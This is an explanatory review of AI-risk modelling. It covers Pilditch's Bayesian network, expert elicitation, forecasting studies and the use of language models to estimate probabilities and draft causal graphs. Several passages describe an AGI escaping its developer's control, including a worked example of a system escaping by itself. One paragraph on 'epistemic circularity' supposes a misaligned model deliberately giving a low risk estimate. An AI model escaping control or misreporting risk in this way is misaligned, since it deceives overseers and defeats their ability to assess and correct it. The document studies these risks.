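Replacing the incentive table with a flat 80%, as in Carlsmith's chain, nearly doubles the risk. Making every AGI opaque has exactly the same effect, since 80% is the value Pilditch gives when nobody can see the danger. If people always recognise a dangerous AGI, the risk falls to about 0.2%. In the original version, about 93% of the probability of catastrophe comes from worlds where the dangers are hidden. So the result depends heavily on the claim that people who see the danger will hold back.

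Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that claim. He finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious developers will know that certain very capable systems are prone to seek power, and that somebody will use such systems anyway. Less cautious developers may have lower estimates of the risk, or accept it for profit or power, which puts pressure on the others to follow. He compares this to climate change, which decades of scientific warnings haven't solved. Pilditch's 1% treats humanity as a single decision-maker. If there were 20 developers, each with an independent 1% chance of wanting the system, the chance that at least one wanted it would be 18%. If the probability of an incentive when the dangers are visible were 40% instead of 1%, the risk by 2070 would be 2.2%.

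Making feasibility and design certain raises the risk to 3.7%, but doesn't change the risk given that an AGI is built. An AGI that has been built must have been feasible and had a design, so those two inputs no longer affect the risk. In this network, disagreement about timelines therefore can't explain disagreement about how dangerous an AGI would be.

Susceptibility can raise the estimated risk more than any other single input. The risk by 2070 is proportional to it, and a value of 20% reduces the result from 7.9% to about 1.6%. Pilditch's distribution for susceptibility extends to nearly 50% at two standard deviations, and a value that high would raise the risk more than removing all doubt about timelines. He suggests that susceptibility could be higher because infrastructure is becoming more connected, or lower because a frightening incident might lead countries to split their networks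 along national borders. He doesn't derive the 20% from either possibility, and recommends further research on the question.

Blindness illustrates the method best but has the least influence of the five roots. Pilditch treats it as independent of opacity, which is doubtful because he says better diagnostic tools and earlier warning incidents would reduce both. Linking the two would barely change the risk, though. If installers were blind only when the AGI was also opaque, with both overall probabilities unchanged, the risk would rise from 1.6% to 1.9%.

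### Logic, borrowed numbers and placeholders

Pilditch colour-coded the table entries by how firm they are. Green marks entries that follow from logic, yellow marks those informed by earlier analyses, and orange marks new considerations that experts hadn't yet estimated. He filled the orange entries with "plausible placeholders".

Of the 68 entries in the tables of the inferred nodes, 43 are zeros that express a logical requirement, for instance that nobody can build an AGI without a design. The table for the catastrophe has 32 rows, and 30 of them are zeros. The zeros are sound if one accepts Pilditch's definitions, but they make the tables look more thoroughly estimated than they are. Apart from the zeros, the 2070 risk depends on only 16 numbers: the five root probabilities, two entries each for misalignment, escape, incentive, build and catastrophe, and one for power. The other 14 entries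 in the incentive table affect the probability that somebody builds an AGI, but not the probability of catastrophe.

Four of the 16 come from earlier work, and none fits its new use exactly. The 65% for feasibility comes from Ajeya Cotra's forecast, and the 65% for design comes from Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith's premise is that building APS systems will be possible *and* affordable, so it already covers both nodes. Carlsmith also based his estimate partly on Cotra's forecast, which concerned the development of transformative AI and not just the supply of computing power. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance that an AGI can be built by 2070, although each source put it at about 65%. Pilditch seems to have counted one forecast twice. With a single factor of 65%, the risk by 2070 would be 2.4%.

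The 80% incentive has a different problem, which is that a single node can't separate the usefulness of agents from developers' fear of them. Carlsmith's remaining 20% mainly reflects the possibility that agentic planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful, so that simpler systems handle most tasks. Pilditch keeps the 80% for an AGI whose dangers are hidden, which is reasonable, and then lowers it for fear of visible dangers. But usefulness depends on the technology and would be the same for every developer, while fear might stop only some of them.

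The 95% in the last table matches Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure assumes that humanity has already lost power. Pilditch uses the number earlier, when an AGI has means, motive and opportunity but hasn't yet acted. Carlsmith gave 65% to high-impact power-seeking and 40% to its leading to disempowerment, but Pilditch has no separate steps for these. Pilditch's susceptibility node partly covers them, which is another reason its value matters so much.

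Most of the remaining 12 numbers are Pilditch's own judgements. He calls the lower incentive entries speculative and the 50% chance of a build without an incentive a strong candidate for further research. He cites Carlsmith for the high probability of misalignment, though Carlsmith gave only 40% to his own related premise about the difficulty of alignment. The 100% for power doesn't follow logically, because a susceptible setting may be necessary for a catastrophe without being sufficient.

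Pilditch says the results are "optimally derived" from his assumptions. The calculation does handle the assumptions correctly, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the risk is about 1.7%. He is open about the difference and invites readers to change the numbers, arrows and nodes.

### The timeline inputs since 2021

The two 65% inputs are old, since Cotra made her forecast in 2020 and Carlsmith published his in April 2021. Pilditch's way of using them produced a late date even by the standards of that time. His network gives a 5.61% chance that somebody builds an AGI by 2043, whereas Carlsmith quotes a median date of 2038 from the forecasting site Metaculus for the first publicly known AGI. The definitions differ, but much of the gap comes from multiplying two probabilities that both start low and rise slowly.

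In the 2023 version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch wrote that the rapid development of GPT models had probably raised several parameters, notably feasibility. He didn't re-estimate them and reported only the risk given that somebody has built an AGI, which doesn't depend on those parameters.

Forecasts for related milestones are now much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group got similar dates from three ways of setting the milestone, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue, and on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The group's model gave a probability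 of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One member, Brendan Halstead, lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for what the model leaves out.

These numbers can't simply replace Pilditch's 65%. Automating software engineering is a narrower achievement than AGI, and the forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them and admit that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. Two of the three forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also gave the highest risk estimates among Carlsmith's nine complete reviews. Still, if AI automates software engineering by 2035, that would leave 35 years to achieve the rest of AGI before 2070. The 3.7% estimate, which treats feasibility and design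 as certain, is now a better starting point for 2070 than the original 1.6%.

Moving the arrival date earlier exposes another problem, because susceptibility, blindness and opacity also rise with the calendar year. In the network, an AGI built in 2035 is therefore *less* dangerous than the same AGI built in 2070. Pilditch writes in the 2023 version that the risk if AGI is built takes nearly 50 years to reach its first 5% and about 30 more to gain the next 5%, and that this acceleration emerges from the model instead of being assumed. It comes from multiplying several probabilities that he assumed would rise in straight lines. In the MTAIR map, an earlier arrival tends to increase the risk because it leaves less time for safety research. Pilditch's network has no arrow from the arrival date to alignment, and he left reactions from one year to the next for later work. Anyone who updates its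 timelines also has to decide whether the other three inputs should depend on the year at all, or on how capable AI has become.

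## Eliciting conditional probabilities

Pilditch chose most of the numbers in his network himself. A team that wants experts to supply them has to ask about every combination of each node's parent states. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so three parents need 8, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. With five parents, an expert has to imagine 32 combinations of five conditions and give consistent answers.

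### Shorter tables

Logic can sometimes fill in most of a table, as in Pilditch's catastrophe node, where 30 of the 32 entries are zeros. Those zeros are justified only if the conditions he requires really are necessary. If a catastrophe could happen without one of them, the table would still give that case a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise.

Noisy-OR is a shortcut for causes that can each produce an effect alone but don't always do so. The expert gives one probability pᵢ for each cause, which is the chance that it would produce the effect by itself. One more number, the leak, covers causes that the graph omits. The table then follows from

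P(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. The University of Washington's *NOISY-OR*, a teaching slide, gives the version for two causes without a leak as p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

In an invented example, a dangerous AI system could get out of its developer's control in three ways. Thieves who try to steal it have a 20% chance of success, an employee who tries to smuggle it out has 10%, and the system itself has 30% if it tries to escape. The leak probability is 5%. If only the thieves try, the probability that the system gets out is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. If all three try, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 52%. The expert gives four numbers instead of eight, and with ten causes would give 11 instead of 1,024.

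The formula assumes that the causes work separately, so that one attempt doesn't make another more likely to succeed. In *Building Decision Models*, Drużdżel calls this "independence of causal influences". The assumption is doubtful even in the example, since an employee could help the thieves.

A mirror-image rule handles causes that prevent an effect, but it can be badly wrong, as Pilditch's incentive table shows. For a powerful AGI whose dangers are visible, he puts the probability of an incentive at 70% if the system is aligned and controllable, 60% if it is misaligned but controllable, and 30% if it is aligned but can escape control. If misalignment and the ability to escape control acted independently, the probability with both would be 0.7 × (0.6 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.7), or 26%, but Pilditch puts it at 1%. Using 26% instead would raise the risk by 2070 from 1.6% to 2.0%.

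Some experimental evidence suggests that people estimate noisy-OR parameters more accurately than full tables, but it comes from relationships that followed the noisy-OR rule. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model*, which compared a hand-built network with a noisy-OR version of it, notes that people widely recommend noisy-OR despite little evidence of how it affects a network's performance.

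Leaving out a weak parent halves the node's probability table. This assumes that the parent adds almost no information about the node once we know the states of the other parents. In Pilditch's network, ignoring the link that blindness creates between misalignment and escape changes the probability that both occur by only one percentage point. But several weak parents that tend to occur together can matter a lot, even if an analyst could safely drop any one of them.

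Analysts can also ask experts for part of a table and estimate the rest from their answers. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) examine this approach in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) compares several ways of approximating a table, using a network for cardiovascular risk. Filling in the missing probabilities works best when they change smoothly from row to row. Pilditch's 1% is an abrupt exception that an analyst could easily miss without asking about that row.

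Drużdżel advises students not to worry too much about the precision of the numbers. That is reasonable for many entries. An analyst can find the exceptions by starting with rough guesses and checking which guesses change the answer. In Pilditch's network, experts' time would be better spent on the susceptibility of the AGI's setting than on blindness.

### Agreeing on the question

Asking fewer questions doesn't help if experts interpret them differently, or if some reject a concept such as HLMI. Specialised terms also bias the sample, because people who aren't already worried about learned optimisation are unlikely to know what a mesa-optimiser is. Most of the usable answers will therefore come from people already worried about it.

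The MTAIR team therefore studied experts' concepts before eliciting probabilities. It adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. Participants sort cards labeled with AI safety terms into whatever groups seem useful, explaining their choices aloud. They can add missing terms or copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, how the groups are related, and whether other people would agree. The team hoped to compare the arrangements and find experts whose understandings of the subject conflicted.

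Modellers can also use interviews of this kind to correct the graph. An expert asked about hardware progress might reply that it depends on whether earlier AI speeds up the economy. The modeller can then add a new arrow to the graph and two estimates to the table.

By late 2021, the team had tried card sorting only on its own members. The only good way it had found to summarise the results was to describe the conversations at length, and its plans depended on feedback. The trials were meant to prepare for eliciting probabilities from experts, but they seem not to have led to that, since the team's 2023 model relied on the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers instead.

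### Conditions that are hard to imagine

Even when experts agree on terms, one of them may think that a row of the probability table describes something impossible. Strictly speaking, a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. An expert who thinks the event is very unlikely can give a number, but has little reason to think hard about it because it hardly affects their own conclusion. That number can still have a large effect when an analyst combines several people's tables.

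Suppose two experts fill in a network where takeoff is either sudden or gradual. The first gives a sudden takeoff a 1% chance and the second gives it 80%. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if takeoff is gradual. If takeoff is sudden, the second puts the risk at 60%, while the first, who has never thought seriously about that case, might answer 10% or 90%. Either answer leaves the first expert's overall risk estimate at about 5% or 6%. But if the analyst averages the experts' probability tables entry by entry, the combined risk is 17% with the first answer and 33% with the second. Averaging the experts' overall risk estimates instead gives 27% either way.

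Other conditions are possible but would probably come about only in an unusual world. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of a steep carbon tax. Forecasters might expect terrible outcomes if governments adopt one, because governments may wait until Florida is under water. The forecasts would make the tax look useless or harmful even if it works, because they reflect what its adoption reveals about the world as well as what the tax causes. The paper avoids this problem by asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

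A table about AI needs the same care. "What is the risk if governments restrict AI development?" could refer to the risk in worlds frightening enough for governments to act, or to the effect of a restriction imposed today. Both questions have sensible answers, but mixing those answers in one table gives a meaningless result.

### Nothing to score and no test of expertise

In most fields, a modeller can eventually check elicited probabilities. The builders of a network for oesophageal cancer, for instance, tested it on data from 185 patients. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes, but these models are meant to prevent those outcomes. They suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and an analyst could compare the result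 with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model.

Karger and colleagues propose another substitute, reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. Forecasters then get feedback within days on questions that won't resolve for decades. If the teams can't see each other's work, each team's best strategy should be to think carefully about the truth and assume that the other team will do the same. They cite earlier work in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events, at least over short periods. They acknowledge that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception.

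Without outcomes, it is also hard to decide whose answers to use. The relevant expert might be a machine learning researcher for one node and an evolutionary biologist for the next. Someone who is good at inventing useful concepts may be poor at assigning probabilities. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that useful estimates required deep knowledge of a field and an understanding of AI development, and that very few people have both. One alternative is superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. That record mostly covers events less than two years away, so they may not be as accurate about extinction by 2100.

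### Conditional trees for AI risk

The largest attempt to elicit conditional probabilities for AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It used a simplified kind of Bayesian network that interviewees could learn in about ten minutes. A conditional tree starts with the estimated probability of a distant outcome and branches on earlier events that would raise or lower that probability. The outcome in this study was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

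Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the risk of extinction and named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. Most trees covered three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Its writers then turned the ideas into 75 precise forecasting questions, so the experts didn't have to write the definitions.

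Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used these quick answers to help narrow the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions. Initially, the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 17%.

McCaslin and colleagues rated the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their view. They expressed it as the share of someone's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average:

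share = 1 − [P(c) × H(U | c) + P(not c) × H(U | not c)] / H(U)

Here U is extinction, c is the earlier event, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain. The table gives results for six of the questions. A change of ×2 means the event would double the estimated risk.

| Event | Superforecasters: change in risk | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: change in risk | Experts: uncertainty removed |
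|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel or housing | ×13.4 | 3.6% | ×1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2030, a panel judges extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | ×1.9 | 1.4% | ×0.8 | 0.2% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | ×23.2 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | ×2.4 | 1.6% | ×1.4 | 3.0% |
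| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | ×1.3 | 0.5% | ×4.2 | 10.2% |
| By 2070, there is no aligned AGI | ×0.8 | 0.4% | ×1.5 | 14.7% |

The last row shows how much an answer can depend on the world a forecaster imagines. Conditioning on the absence of an aligned AGI raised the experts' estimate but lowered the superforecasters'. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence as a sign that nobody had built any AGI, whereas the experts' answers make more sense if they pictured a world with misaligned systems. The question would have been clearer with separate nodes for whether anyone builds AGI and whether it is aligned.

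A few people had a large effect on the averages. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave the first event in the table only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the risk to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's total risk therefore came from worlds where the event happens, and the formula gives a share of 25%. Without this forecaster's answer, the group's average for the question would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

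The project's main result compares the interview questions with some of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. The superforecasters rated both sets, and among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favours the interview questions because the team had chosen most of them from a pool of 75 for their high ratings, some of which came from the same superforecasters. It also measures only how much people *expect* to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying them again after 2030 to see whether they did. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasts.

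The number of estimates needed grew quickly when the project tried to combine its best questions. Four yes-or-no events make 16 scenarios, and forecasters had to estimate the probability of each scenario and the risk of extinction in it. The team asked only the superforecasters to do this, and seven did. Their average estimate of the risk was 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. The starting level was 0.94%, higher than in the earlier survey mostly because two people had raised their estimates, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The increases could reflect recent news or the effect of thinking through 16 scenarios.

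Even these experienced forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first. The probability of extinction must be at least P(U | c) × P(c), which is the probability that extinction and the event c both happen. For example, someone who gives c a 40% chance and extinction given c a 5% chance must put extinction at 2% or more, so an answer of 1% is inconsistent. The survey software caught such errors and asked people to revise their answers, but it could not check whether the answers were reasonable.

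The experts were willing to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them. The team first chose questions for them using ratings from five of its own members and collaborators who knew the experts' views well. These substitutes did badly, and their ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings, although the sample was tiny.

### Language models as estimators

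Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are cheaper than human experts and don't tire. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. They gave each LLM the graph and a description of the nodes, then asked for the probability of each state in every row of the nodes' conditional probability tables. They rescaled the answers in each row to add up to 100% and compared them with the published tables.

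Most of the LLMs came closer to the networks' probabilities than a baseline that gave every state the same probability. They beat the simple baselines even for nodes with up to five parents. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse than ordinary models from the same companies. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and the equal-probability baseline is easy to beat. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make an LLM's estimates good enough for safety-critical uses. The networks were also public, so the LLMs might have seen some of the answers in training.

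The estimates were most useful in combination with data. Nafar and colleagues treated an LLM's answer as if it were a number of extra observations:

pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total cases)

where qᵢ is the LLM's probability for state i, cᵢ is the number of observed cases in that state, and α is the number of cases the LLM's answer is worth. If the LLM says 20%, α is 10, and two of three real cases are in the state, the result is 4 / 13, or 31%. With GPT-4o's estimates, as few as three real cases gave better tables than 30 cases without them. For the later nodes of an AI risk network, however, there are no cases to count, and the formula simply returns the LLM's answer.

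Studies of other statistical models support a similarly limited use. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a method for obtaining starting assumptions from LLMs for predictive models. Jackson and colleagues point out that it was tested on well-defined tasks such as clinical classification, and that nodes in an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), ChatGPT's more confident suggestions were often worse than its vaguer ones. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) reports that using chatbots saved weeks in a study of brain cancer, and recommends that doctors review the suggested distributions instead of producing their own. However, seeing a number first might influence experts' judgement.

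The brain cancer study also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok agreed more closely than three human experts probably would. Agreement is reassuring when the estimators reach their answers independently, but LLMs are trained on much of the same text.

### Asking AI systems about AI risk

The same closeness appears when LLMs estimate the risk from AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

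| | LLMs | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk concludes that the LLMs' answers are probably not independent judgements. About 18% of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and their training data may have included the published results of the original survey. In a Bayesian network, the training data would be a common cause of all 241 answers. An analyst who treated the LLMs as 241 experts and fitted a distribution to their answers would get one too narrow to reflect the disagreement among the people who wrote the training text.

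Some patterns in the answers are harder to explain as LLMs repeating their training data. More expensive LLMs, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When LLMs reasoned more, their best guesses barely changed, but the upper end of the range they considered plausible rose. Kauk suggests that newer systems' answers may partly reflect some knowledge of their own abilities, but the results don't show this. Newer LLMs also agreed more closely with one another, possibly just because they share more training data.

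The survey asked for a single overall probability, so it doesn't test how well LLMs can fill in a table. Echoing may be less of a problem with a table, because few people have published a probability for, say, a developer's incentive to deploy a system that is visibly misaligned but controllable. But this also means the LLM has less information to draw on, and an analyst has few published figures to check its answer against.

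Jackson and colleagues describe a further problem, "epistemic circularity", in which the system making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Modellers of AI-enabled cyberattacks have already experimented with using LLMs as experts. As systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. In the worst case, a misaligned system that understood how people would use its estimate would have a reason to give a low estimate of the risk. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both give a low estimate, that estimate is not evidence of safety.

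Because human experts are so scarce, Jackson and colleagues still recommend using LLMs, but in the kind of structured process designed for human panels and with experts overseeing the results. An analyst could also compare LLMs' answers with people's on questions that resolve soon, such as the 2030 questions from the conditional trees. If the LLMs did well, that would support using them for similar nodes, but it wouldn't show that their answers about misaligned AI are honest.

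## Extracting the graph from text with language models

LLMs can also draft the graph. Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR project (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), the subject of a 2025 master's thesis in philosophy and economics, uses them to turn a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network. The software takes minutes, but the LLM, rather than the argument's author, supplied most of the probabilities in its main example.

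Building such maps by hand is slow. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, Meyer estimates from the MTAIR team's reports and the model's complexity that the team's approach took 200 to 400 expert-hours per model, including interviews and revisions. Hand-built maps also go out of date, and updating one can mean rebuilding much of it. Software could redraw a map whenever the source text was revised, or map a whole literature instead of a few famous papers.

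### Five stages

Meyer (2025), in *AMTAIR*, divides the work as follows.

1. **Text intake.** The software converts papers and blog posts to a uniform format, records details such as the author and date, and selects the passages that contain arguments.
2. **Argument extraction.** An LLM (GPT-4 or Claude) lists the variables and the causal links between them. The software then generates a question for each probability the graph needs, and the LLM answers these questions.
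3. **Data transformation.** Ordinary code turns the LLM's output into a table with one row per node. It checks that the graph has no cycles and that probabilities add up to 1.
4. **Network construction.** The software builds the Bayesian network, with a conditional probability table for each node.
5. **Visual display.** Users see an interactive graph with nodes coloured from red (unlikely) to green (likely), and can click on a node to see its table.

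Meyer split the extraction into two steps, first structure and then probabilities, because of problems with a first attempt. Half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no clear relation to the text, and each run produced a different graph. The split lets a person correct the structure before the LLM adds probabilities.

### One premise in two notations

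ArgDown is an existing plain-text notation for arguments. The main claim comes first, with supporting claims and objections indented beneath it. Meyer kept the layout but changed its meaning, so that an indented line names a cause of the line above instead of a reason to believe it. Carlsmith's final premise, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, then looks roughly like this:

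```
[Catastrophe]: Humanity permanently loses most of its potential.
  + [Disempowerment]: AI systems hold power over all of humanity.
```

This change excludes purely evidential links, such as the analogy with humans' power over chimpanzees, so Meyer's version must omit them or treat them as causal.

BayesDown, which Meyer invented, adds probabilities to ArgDown. These are the figures in AMTAIR's output for the same premise, with simplified labels:

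```
[Catastrophe]: Humanity permanently loses most of its potential.
  {"priors": {"p(catastrophe)": "0.05"},
   "posteriors": {"p(catastrophe | disempowerment)": "0.95",
                  "p(catastrophe | no disempowerment)": "0.0"}}
  + [Disempowerment]: AI systems hold power over all of humanity.
    {"priors": {"p(disempowerment)": "0.208"}}
```

Here "priors" are a node's overall probabilities, and "posteriors" are the entries in its conditional probability table. The overall probability of a node with parents follows from the tables, so storing it separately allows the two to conflict. They conflict in this example, since 0.208 × 0.95 is about 20%, not 5%. The 5% is Carlsmith's own total. The 0.208 equals 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4, the product of the probabilities of his first three premises, so the LLM may have left out the fourth and fifth. Including them would give 5.4% for disempowerment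 and 5.1% for catastrophe.

Meyer's simplest test case, a textbook network in which rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet and rain makes it less likely that the sprinkler is on, has a similar error. The tables imply a 32% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 45% chance that the grass is wet, but the output swaps these two figures. The thesis calls the probabilities coherent because each distribution is complete and adds up to 1, a check that can't detect a swap. The display also labels each node with its stored probability instead of calculating one from the tables, so a viewer wouldn't notice either mistake.

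### Numbers the author never gave

AMTAIR's network for Carlsmith's report has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the software generated more than 100 probability questions for it. Some are redundant, because the software asks for the probability of both a state and its opposite. But however the arrows are arranged, a network of this size needs at least 59 independent probabilities, even if every node has only two states. Meyer says the LLM used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. Carlsmith's calculation has only six probabilities, so the LLM must have inferred most of the network's values.

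The published prompt for this step is an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities. It includes the questions and the ArgDown structure but has no place for the author's text. Unless that text is still in the conversation, the LLM can use only the node descriptions and what it learned in training. This is closer to filling in the tables of a given network from an LLM's own knowledge, the task Nafar and colleagues set, than to reading an author's opinions.

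For example, one node represents the decision to deploy a potentially misaligned system. AMTAIR puts the probability of deployment at 90% if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, 75% if incentives are strong and it is not, 60% if incentives are weak and it is deceptive, and 30% if incentives are weak and it is not. These probabilities are plausible, but none is among Carlsmith's six. BayesDown has no field to record whether a number came from the author or the LLM.

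A mistaken attribution can end up in policy advice. Meyer considers requiring developers to get a safety certificate before deployment, and supposes that this would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. Existential risk then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. The thesis attributes the 70% to Carlsmith's original model, but that model has no separate premise about deployment. The fall in risk also follows almost entirely from the assumed cut, because reducing one factor in a product by about three quarters reduces the product by the same proportion.

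Matching the author's total is little evidence that the input probabilities are right. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists one set of probabilities for Carlsmith's premises in the main text, which multiplies to 6.4%, and another in the footnotes, which multiplies to 4.5%. The chapter gives the total as about 5% both times, but neither set matches Carlsmith's six numbers.

When an author expresses a probability only in words, Meyer proposes converting them to a number, such as about 85% for "very likely", preferably with a range. If the text gives no indication of the probability, the software assumes maximum uncertainty, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. That would be a strong claim about something like nuclear war, although Meyer calls the assumption conservative. Leaving the entry blank would be more faithful to an author who never gave an opinion.

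### Checking against hand-made graphs

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who have experience in formal logic and argument analysis, independently made graphs by hand for comparison. According to the thesis's *Preface*, they mapped Carlsmith's paper and one by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) about how current and near-term AI might contribute to existential risk.

For the second paper, their graphs agreed almost perfectly on the main risk factors and how those factors relate to AI. Their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points on questions such as how likely nuclear conflict is if political decision-making is compromised. Some of the agreement on structure may come from the notation both used, ArgDown, which imposes a hierarchy without loops.

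This mainly shows how well two people agree with each other. The thesis also reports that the software, AMTAIR, found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's paper and that its probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations. Such a range can be easy to hit if two readers are 30 points apart. Meyer gives no count of matching nodes or arrows. The thesis mentions 70–80% structural accuracy as a level at which the software might be useful, not as a measured result. The abstract of *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* calls the validation "preliminary".

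The gain in speed is clearer. Each person needed four to six hours for the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. But even six hours is a small fraction of the 200 to 400 hours that Meyer estimates for an MTAIR model. Much of the MTAIR team's work was consulting experts and deciding what disputed terms meant, and faster reading doesn't replace that work.

In *Discussion*, Meyer expects the software to do worst when an author leaves a connection unstated. Suppose a writer says that current methods might achieve alignment, but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives, but miss that the second undermines the first. Meyer also proposes testing the system on contradictory, circular and deceptive texts, but reports no such tests.

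Meyer defends imperfect graphs on the grounds that people rarely map complex arguments, so the realistic alternative is no graph. The software's failures can also expose ambiguities that readers had missed. These are good reasons to use AMTAIR for first drafts that an expert then corrects, but weaker reasons to use it to map whole literatures, because nobody would have time to check each graph.

### Measured accuracy on other texts

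Other researchers have measured how well LLMs extract causal graphs, usually with an F1 score. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the LLM's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the LLM finds). A perfect score is 1.

LLMs do well when the text states causal links clearly. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 scored above 0.85 on clean benchmark texts, and lower when the researchers added noise. LLMs can also rebuild small textbook networks without data. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports exact or nearly exact results for two of these, but roughly 20 to 40 wrong, missing or reversed arrows for larger ones. Such networks are widely published, so an LLM may partly be reproducing them from its training data.

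Extracting graphs from real papers is much harder. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha et al., 2025) tested ten LLMs on 292 papers that each included a causal diagram, with 25 nodes and 37 arrows on average. The models had to reconstruct each diagram from the paper's text alone. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535, even though the scoring gave credit for anything the text supported. When only arrows that matched the original diagram counted, it scored 0.297.

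About 88% of the arrows drawn by Claude Opus 4.5 had some support in the text, but only 33% matched the authors' diagrams. Some of the unmatched arrows may still be reasonable readings, since a text can be compatible with several graphs. The LLM almost never reversed an arrow, unlike Meyer's first attempt. Giving LLMs the correct node names helped little, so the main difficulty was working out which nodes the authors had connected. Scores were roughly half as high on the papers that left the most unstated.

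Newer LLMs may read better, but the text leaves out some of the information needed to build the graph. About 12% of the nodes in the authors' diagrams appeared nowhere in their papers, even indirectly, so an LLM could only guess at them.

### Dependencies the author never asserted

An LLM can guess a causal graph well enough that readers can't tell it is guessing. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on social media posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The LLMs drew causal graphs from the posts, choosing from a fixed list of variables, and the researchers compared these with graphs based on official reports. When the researchers repeated the test with posts that contained no relevant information, GPT-5.5 still drew graphs.

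| Hurricane and posts | F1 | Arrows drawn that were correct | Correct arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irma, relevant posts | 0.71 | 64% | 45% |
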